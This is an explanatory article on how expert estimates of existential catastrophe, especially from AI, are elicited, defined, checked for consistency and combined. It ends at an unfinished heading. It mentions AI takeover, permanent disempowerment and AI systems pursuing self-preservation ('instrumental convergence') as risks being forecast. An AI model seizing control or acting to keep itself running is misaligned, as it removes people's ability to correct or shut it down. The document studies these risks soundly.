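# Combining expert estimates of existential catastrophe and of the chance that science averts it

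## What the estimates are and where they come from

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. Most estimates come from asking people such as philosophers, biologists, AI researchers, and forecasters with a good record on shorter-range questions. Researchers call collecting these judgments *elicitation* and combining them into one estimate *aggregation*. Some studies also ask how far research or safeguards could lower the risk. The answers differ enormously. For AI alone, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. It also includes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks any number is a wild guess and the event is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

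The figure that brought the subject to a mass audience came from a post on X in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also quote a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, whose broader warning covered extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and gave no number. The British radio station Gaydio reported that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence, which could arise once AI builds smarter versions of itself.

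### What a number like 10% reports

A figure like Hubinger's is a *degree of belief*, which measures how strongly one person expects something on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 10% thinks it is exactly as likely as blindly drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Textbooks usually explain degrees of belief through bets, but a winning bet on extinction could not be collected. Two people with the same evidence can hold different numbers without either having made an arithmetic mistake, but each person's own numbers must be consistent. For example, someone who says "more than 10%" for the next decade must also say more than 10% for the next thirty years, and less than 90% for the chance that AI does not kill everyone by 2036.

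The more traditional meaning of probability is a frequency. The data scientist Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, explains this with dice and weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain is accurate if it rains on one in six of the days with that forecast. A probability of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction would happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. The nearest thing to a frequency is a record of related events, which exists for asteroids.

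Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, estimated how often an object about 100 kilometres across strikes the Earth. He chose that size because the energy of such an impact would kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. One extrapolation from craters on the Moon gave 0.03 such impacts per billion years, and an older crater equation gave 0.37. Extrapolating from the sizes and close approaches of known near-Earth asteroids gave 0.033. That last rate is about 1 in 300 million per century, which Stern cites as the odds for the next century.

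It is really a long-run average, and Salotti himself puts the next hundred years far lower. No known near-Earth asteroid is that large, and a giant one would generally need millions of years to drift into a threatening orbit. What remains is mainly giant comets on very long orbits. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them cross the Earth's path, that each returns roughly every 165,000 years, and that each passage carries a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of a hit. Over a century that gives

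1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

or about 1 in 450 billion, some 1,500 times smaller than the average. So even here the count does not settle the matter alone. Somebody has to judge which count applies to the present century, and how far to trust a curve at sizes where nobody has observed a single example. Salotti describes the figure of 1.5 comets as "very approximate".

Most natural hazards have a record of past events that researchers can debate. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence for each cause, gives one flood-basalt eruption (a lava flow lasting up to hundreds of thousands of years) every 20 to 30 million years, and one nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst every 250 to 500 million years. The survival of the genus *Homo* also limits how high the combined risk from all natural causes could be. One calculation in the review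 puts their annual risk, the probability of the event in one year given that it has not happened before, below 1 in 870,000, though a critic objects that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not. Engineered pathogens and AI have no comparable record, so counting past events cannot settle disagreements about them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while two biosecurity researchers in the same review rate extinction from that cause "extremely low".

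Experts who use these figures among themselves know that they rest on intuition, but other listeners may not. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has given 10% to 20% for AI, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that most of the probabilities people meet, in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, so an expert who states one implies a procedure too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who gives your portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. You would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Outsiders may also find a figure more alarming than experts do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points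 out that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane on those odds.

### Residual risk and the chance of averting

Ord estimates the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million over the next century, about 300 times Salotti's long-run average. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about the effects of an impact, not how often impacts happen. Ord thinks a 10-kilometre asteroid could well end humanity, and does not rule that out for smaller ones. Salotti thinks a 10-kilometre impact would leave safe places on Earth.

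Every estimate in this field contains both parts. There is the *hazard*, the dangerous development itself, such as an impact or an engineered pathogen, before any response succeeds or fails. And there is the question of whether people cope. As ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the condition for extinction, our ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be insufficient. Written as probabilities, for one hazard and one *time window* (the period in which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right):

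residual risk = P(hazard arises in the window) × P(catastrophe, given the hazard and the response)

chance of averting = 1 − P(catastrophe, given the hazard and the response)

The *residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe after accounting for the expected response. Suppose a panel gives a 40% chance that some hazard arises by 2100, and a 25% chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does, given the research and safeguards the panel expects. The second figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The residual risk is 40% × 25% = 10%, and the chance of averting catastrophe if the hazard arises is 75%. The product is exact as long as this catastrophe cannot happen without the hazard.

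Many other pairs of estimates also multiply to 10%, but they imply very different values for research. In each row below, research raises the chance of averting catastrophe by five percentage points.

| P(hazard arises) | P(catastrophe given hazard and response) | Residual risk | Residual risk after the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 6% |

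Three experts who all say "10%" could therefore differ by a factor of six on how much the same scientific advance would reduce the risk, and a survey of only the total risk would not show this disagreement.

Salotti's paper applies the split to a real hazard. He expects about a thousand years of warning before a giant asteroid impact. Even with that much time, he gives deflection a low probability of success, but he thinks there is a high probability that humanity could settle on other planets, so the second factor is small. A giant comet would come with very little warning, and he rates extinction in that case as highly probable, though not certain.

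Public statements about AI seldom separate the factors. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised Hubinger's claim as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". The post, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, doesn't include that condition. If Hubinger meant an all-things-considered estimate, the 10% already accounts for how much he expects safeguards to reduce the risk. On Maxwell's reading, the risk with proper safeguards would be lower than 10%, but nobody has stated by how much.

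Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has come closer to estimating the hazard and the chance of averting it separately. That month he described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November he gave one. The summary of his interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at 1 in 3, if nobody slows down. Separately, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. Multiplying a third by a half would not give the residual risk. Even odds are the upper limit for each approach, and several together might do better (Christiano hopes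 that AI systems will find the solution along the way). The 1 in 3 figure also assumes no slowdown, although slowing down is one possible response. And loss of control might not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what follows.

### From a conference poll to organised panels

One often-repeated early estimate comes from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. An encyclopedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*, reproduces the breakdown: 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war, and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.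 Climate change was not on the list. The conference report advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and warned that they probably reflected the participants' cognitive biases.

The 2008 survey's 19% has spread more widely than the warning that came with it. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. The poster reported telling people that the risk of extinction within a century was "~10% or 5-19%", and named three sources. The first was the 2008 survey, which supplied the 19%. The second was the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change (led by Nicholas Stern, not the data scientist above). It assumed an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which compounds to 9.5% over a hundred years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The review chose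 the 0.1% to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, and did not try to estimate the risk. The third source was a magazine article that cited the 2008 survey again, so the three sources amount to one informal poll, counted twice, and one assumption made for discounting.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) replaced the poll as the standard reference. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, which already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future. Most of that risk comes from unaligned artificial intelligence, at 1 in 10, while he puts climate change at 1 in 1,000. These are one person's considered judgements, and Ord says they should convey only orders of magnitude.

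The same year Michael Aird, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, began a public database of such estimates. It is useful but easy to misuse, as Aird's notes make clear. Many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length, so twenty similar entries are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones. Entries under one heading often cover different time periods, and some concern extinction while others concern existential catastrophe in general. Aird was often unsure exactly what an estimator meant. The database was last updated in May 2023, so it does not include the 2026 figures.

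Organised panels deal with part of this by asking many people the same question in the same words. The largest efforts have been the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, and several surveys of AI researchers. But this does not make different panels comparable with each other. In a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner prints, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. "Catastrophic harm" can fall far short of extinction, so this figure does not measure the same thing as Hubinger's, even though the two look similar.

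*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems to make the forecasts. It involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. The systems forecast death tolls of different sizes, from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population, on the reasoning that the smaller ones can be observed and may provide evidence about the larger ones. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

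### Who uses the figures

Politicians have quoted these estimates. According to Stern, the Australian politician Andrew Leigh used Ord's 1 in 6 in a speech. Stern suspects the number has just the right psychological weight, because 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving. In Britain, Gaydio reported, Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Harford says people also use such estimates for less earnest purposes, including small talk, attention and reputation, and doubts that swapping them is a good way to begin a conversation about policy. Some critics would keep the numbers out of decisions altogether.

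People rely on these estimates most heavily when deciding where to put money and working lives. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers, a mathematician on the institute's advisory panel, gives the reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026): if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion.

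The calculation works only if 0.1% means a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the total risk. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save a tenth as many lives. The calculation also requires the estimates to be meaningful as magnitudes. Stern suggests reading degrees of belief as a ranking, so that Ord's table ranks AI as more dangerous than climate change and the particular values matter little. A ranking would be enough to choose which danger to work on first if all of them were equally easy to reduce, but it can't produce the figure of eight million lives, or any other number to compare with the cost of the work. The total risk also doesn't show whether the cut is feasible. To achieve Gowers's cut, mathematicians would have to raise the chance of averting the hazard by 0.25 percentage points if the hazard has a 40% chance of occurring, but by 2 points if it has a 5% chance.

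## Defining the catastrophe and the time window

Gowers's figure of eight million lives follows only if the catastrophe is extinction, but many people who quote a risk from AI mean something wider. "P(doom)" is insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner notes that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A loss of control could be permanent without killing anyone. The time windows also differ, with Coxon's ending around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. Averaging two estimates that differ in these ways does not give the probability of any specific event.

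### From a death toll to lost potential

The simplest definitions are based on how many people die or survive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the XPT, in which specialists and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) judged long-run threats to humanity. The XPT defined a "catastrophe" as the death within five years of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of that period (about 800 million people today), and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

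*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the XPT, points out that possibly nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under the five-year limit. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's wars each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. Forecasters thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

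Some panels use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction but are slightly more worried here, though these are different people answering about a different danger.

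Surveys of AI researchers have defined the catastrophe more vaguely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI that can match people at every task) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives cases that fall on either side of each definition.

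| Event | A case that counts | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity dead within five years | A war that kills a billion people in a year, even if civilisation recovers | A plague that kills 20% evenly over thirty years |
| Extinction, as fewer than 5,000 people left | A pandemic with 3,000 survivors | A permanent collapse to 100 million subsistence farmers |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI systems take control for good and leave people alive | A takeover that people reverse after twenty years |
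| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | Whatever the respondent finds extremely bad | Whatever the respondent finds merely bad |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential | The permanent collapse to subsistence farming | The war that kills a billion people, if civilisation recovers |

### What losing potential means

Most writers on existential risk mean the last row, which is the hardest to turn into a question. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) first considers defining the catastrophe as extinction and finds this too broad. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. And the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if our descendants evolved into another species, equally intelligent and sentient. The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out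 a permanent world dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ord both cover such cases by speaking of humanity's "potential". Greaves asks what that word could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, humanity would lose no potential under a totalitarian world regime that had about a 1% chance of being overthrown and would otherwise last until humanity died out, because the best future would still be possible. Ord has also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that many scenarios worry people precisely because humanity would not act that way.

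Greaves concludes that "potential" should mean *expected value*, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On the simplest version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. C therefore has to destroy at least a large part of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves says that one might set α at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

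Two respondents who agree on every fact about the regime can still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe if they use different values of α. Suppose immediate extinction scores 0, humanity's prospects before the takeover score 100, life under the regime scores 2, and an overthrow restores the 100. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The loss is about 97, so the takeover is a catastrophe at both α = 50% and α = 90%. With a 30% chance of overthrow, the expected value is about 31 and the loss about 69, so the takeover is a catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

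The catastrophe can also be hard to date. In another of Greaves's cases, advanced AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows until the public finds out years later. Expected value, judged on the public's evidence, falls sharply on the day of the discovery, so the simple formula counts the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers a version that counts only what an event would bring about, not what it is evidence for. That version dates the catastrophe to the takeover, which seems right, but then an existential catastrophe could happen before a forecast's deadline without anyone being able to mark the forecast correct.

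Defining the catastrophe by a head count avoids these problems but excludes any AI takeover that leaves people alive, and such takeovers may be a large part of the risk from AI.

### The nesting check

An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Extending a deadline therefore cannot lower the probability that an event happens before it, and premature extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, which includes it.

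The XPT defines catastrophe by death toll, so its definition only partly overlaps with that of existential catastrophe. It includes wars from which humanity could recover and excludes a bloodless takeover, which could be an existential catastrophe. For any deadline this century, however, extinction as the XPT defines it would also count as an XPT catastrophe. A decline slow enough to escape the catastrophe definition would have to stay under 10% in every five-year period, and at that pace the population would take almost 700 years to fall from eight billion to 5,000.

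The XPT medians pass this check, and dividing them gives the implied share of catastrophes that end in extinction. That share is about three in ten for the experts (6% over 20%) and about one in nine for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians and may not match what any single forecaster believes. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about whether humanity recovers from a disaster, and more argument about how often disasters start would not settle that. The same division can cast doubt on a pair of estimates that passes the check. The forecasting site Metaculus has shown a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 alongside a series of questions implying about a 12% chance that the population falls by more than 95%. Both can be right only if humanity survives 39 out of 40 such collapses.

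The 2023 survey of AI researchers fails the check. The researchers gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

| What causes it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

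Adding a deadline lowered the mean, as it should. But respondents gave a higher probability to disaster from losing control of advanced AI than to disaster from AI advances in general, and the median was twice as high. The general question should have received the higher estimate, because it also covers other routes to disaster, such as someone using an obedient system to kill people. No respondent saw more than one of the three questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Chance probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone typically produces), and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. It is more likely that naming a route to disaster made the disaster easier to imagine.

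A second reversal in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is harder to excuse. The question about long-run effects went to 2,704 people and the three questions above went to 2,637, so nearly the same people answered both. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but their answers on extinction or disempowerment, which most people would call extremely bad, average 16.6%. If each person had given extremely bad outcomes at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment, the means would follow the same order. Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or may expect AI to cause extinction before it matches human abilities. Unless many respondents hold one of these views, a good number gave extinction or disempowerment more probability than the broader category that includes it.

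Estimates for specific causes can also be checked against an overall estimate. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that the median biorisk expert expected no bioweapon attack by a state or non-state actor to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The same group gave a median 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by that date. These answers are compatible only if the 8% comes from other routes, such as an escape from a laboratory. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a deliberate release by an AI system, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

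### From a deadline to an annual risk

Forecasts with different deadlines become comparable once they are converted to an annual risk. Take one person's probability that an event happens by an earlier date, P_earlier, and by a later date, P_later. To reach the later date safely, the world must first reach the earlier date and then get through the years between:

1 − P_later = (1 − P_earlier) × P(no event between the dates, given none before)

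If the annual risk r stays constant between the dates, the last factor is (1 − r) multiplied by itself once for each year. Solving for r gives

r = 1 − ((1 − P_later) / (1 − P_earlier))^(1/years)

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applied this to the XPT medians for a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, and used the results in an economic model of faster science. The period starts in 2023 because the tournament ended in late 2022. For the experts, the ratio between 2030 and 2050 is 0.92 / 0.9878 = 0.9314. Its twentieth root is 0.9965, so the annual risk is about 0.35%.

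| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual, 2023–2030 | Annual, 2030–2050 | Annual, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' cumulative estimate of the risk to 2100 is two and a half times the superforecasters'. The annual figures show that the groups disagree only about the years before 2050, when the experts' estimate is five or six times as high.

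Annual rates can also be compared with history. The XPT's forecasters most often put the historical rate of natural plagues this deadly at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, from which several teams calculated a 20–24% chance by 2100. The final medians for natural pathogens were much lower, about 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for experts. The superforecasters' median is equivalent to 0.04% to 0.07% a year, roughly a fifth of the historical rate or less. Most forecasters had lowered the historical rate, usually citing modern medicine.

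The experts' sevenfold drop after 2050 may be unreliable, because the formula describes one person's beliefs rather than a group's medians. The expert who gives the median answer for 2050 may be far from the median for 2100. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual risk, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| Expert B | 8% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Expert C | 9% | 30% | 0.52% |
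| Group median | 8% | 10% | 0.04% if calculated from the medians |

The median of their own annual risks is 0.19%, more than four times the rate that the medians imply. If some people skip one of the dates, the rate calculated from the medians can be negative. Converting each person's answers to annual risks before taking the median avoids these problems. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted individual XPT answers, but over the single span from 2023 to 2100. With only one deadline, the conversion keeps everyone in the same order, which avoids the problem with medians, but it can't show when the danger peaks.

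The XPT also had only 14 biorisk experts. With 14 answers, the median lies halfway between the seventh and the eighth, and one person's change of mind can move it. Clancy notes that most of the changes in annual risk are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians and treats them as weak evidence. The rise towards mid-century at least appears in both groups. The steep fall afterwards in the experts' estimates depends on a difference of 2.25 percentage points between two medians, and I would put little weight on it in any decision.

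### Constant risk and a single transition

Suppose Hubinger's risk for the next decade is exactly 10%, and the same risk applies in every later decade. From 2026 to 2100 there are 7.4 decades, so the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 54%. (Adding up the decades would give 74%, which is wrong because a catastrophe can't strike a world that it has already ended.)

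A constant rate suits asteroids, since a century without an impact is almost no evidence about the next one. It suits AI badly if most of the danger comes from one transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. If people survive that transition, much of the risk may be behind them. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036, a 95% chance that it arrives by 2100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. The risk by 2036 is 50% × 20% = 10%, the same as before. The risk by 2100 is 95% × 20% = 19%, not the 54% that a constant rate gives, and it can't exceed 20% however late the deadline. The annual risk falls from about 1% in the first decade to 0.16% afterwards.

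Extending a short forecast therefore requires an assumption about how the danger develops that the forecast doesn't contain, and so does splitting a long forecast into years. Clancy expects engineered pandemics to become more likely in a sudden step, when small groups gain the ability to make new viruses, but the XPT medians don't include a date for that step. If the experts' rate of 0.18% a year continues until the step, the rate afterwards must be about 0.53% a year for a step in 2040, or about 0.9% for one in 2045, to reach a total of 8% by 2050. After adjusting for other ways the world may end or change, Clancy chose steps in 2037 for the experts and 2038 for the superforecasters, partly because the resulting rates don't depend too heavily on the exact year.

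### What the organiser has to write down

An organiser can settle most of this in the wording of the question. For extinction, a usable question is "What is the probability that, on at least one day between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100, fewer than 5,000 humans are alive?" Calendar dates matter because "within the next century" refers to a later period each time someone repeats it. Ord's century ends in 2120, and Williams had to put Ord's estimate for engineered pathogens alongside estimates for periods ending in 2100 or 2115.

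If the definition counts deaths over several years, the organiser needs a rule for disasters that straddle the deadline, such as a pandemic that starts in 2098 and passes the 10% mark in 2102. For disempowerment, the organiser has to say how unlikely recovery must be for the loss of control to count as permanent, and whether the event happens when people lose control or when the loss becomes irreversible. Nobody can observe permanence by a deadline, so a question that will be scored needs a substitute, such as people being unable to change or shut down the systems governing them for ten consecutive years. A takeover in 2095 would not meet that test before the deadline, and the organiser should tell respondents whether to include it.

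The definition also needs a rule for classifying catastrophes with more than one cause. If an AI system designs and releases a pathogen, the deaths could count under AI, under engineered pathogens, or under both. If they count under both, anyone who adds up the categories will count them twice. The instructions should state whether respondents should account for the safeguards they expect. The XPT asked for all-things-considered estimates, and Williams notes that this left each forecaster to guess which policies governments would adopt.

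The organiser should ask the same people about every outcome and every date, and keep each person's answers. Then a respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance and existential catastrophe 3% can see the conflict and correct it before anyone calculates a median.

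## Choosing the experts and asking the questions

Between 2023 and 2026, three groups answered similar questions about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Researchers who publish at leading AI venues gave a median of 5%. People who lead work on existential risk gave 25%, and the audience at a public event at Harvard gave somewhere between 40% and 60%. Much of the gap probably comes from who was in each group and why they were there, though the questions also differed a little and AI advanced a good deal over those years. The choice of whom to invite therefore has a large effect on the result.

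### How organisers find their experts

The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. To avoid picking experts itself, the group collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at five AI conferences and in one journal, then emailed the 20,066 people whose addresses it could find. In an earlier trial, people offered $50 had responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the group offered $50 to everyone. In total, 2,778 people took part.

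Their answers date from October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but those results do not appear to have come out, and the *FAQ* on its method still lists them as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The 2023 survey asked which speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35% chose slower and 38% faster. Because the questions differed, the two results don't show that anyone changed their mind. A wish to slow down also can't be converted into a probability, since one person may want a pause at a 2% risk of catastrophe while another opposes it at 20%.

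The 25% comes from a very different sample. In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The mean was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the AI authors. The summit question covered every cause, not only AI, which should raise the answers somewhat, but its 2100 deadline should lower them.

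One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, pointed them to memos by central figures in the same circle, polled them, and presented the result as what the field's leaders think. An organiser answered that attendees had voted many of the memos up, and that many had probably filled in the survey before reading them. This answers the objection about the memos but not the one about who was invited. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, so a poll of people who do will miss most of the sceptics, however careful the wording.

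An audience can select itself even more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI authors. Besides self-selection, the paper lists other possible reasons for the gap: the organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets, people ticked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because they all changed at once.

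Besides avoiding self-selection, a survey's designers must decide what the experts should be expert in. A person can build AI systems for years without encountering the arguments that they might be catastrophic. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for whose estimates to trust.

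The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel takes a third approach. The institute behind the XPT set it up in June 2025 to question the same people every month for three years. Its organisers chose more than 300 experts by position and reputation: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer. Because the membership stays much the same, a shift in the median is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds.

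In the panel's first three rounds, an expert's profession made little difference to their answers about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. If that holds for questions about catastrophe too, an organiser need not worry much about the balance between economists and computer scientists. The choice between people who already work on the danger and people who do not would matter more.

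The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. Experts and superforecasters gave the high figures already mentioned for an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public's median was 35%. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a disaster directly caused by AI that kills 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold the XPT used for "catastrophe". Experts answered once for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and once for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

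| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve before 2030. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and provoke protective laws. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% in the rapid world. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent separately, which avoids the problem with dividing one median by another. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

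Another 2026 project, which produced the 21.5% figure for "catastrophic harm" by 2030, mainly asked specialists to set priorities. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries judged which risks were most urgent, who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible for dealing with the risks.

Set side by side, the panels differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer.

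| Panel | How people came to be in it | Number | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Everyone with a findable address | 1,321 on this wording | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Chose to attend | Not comparable | Nearly the same | 40–60% |
| Summit, 2026 | Invited as leaders in the field | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
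| Standing panel's experts, 2026 | Chosen by position and reputation | Over 300 members | AI kills 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| XPT, 2022 | Recruited as experts or superforecasters | 169 in all | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

### Who declines to answer

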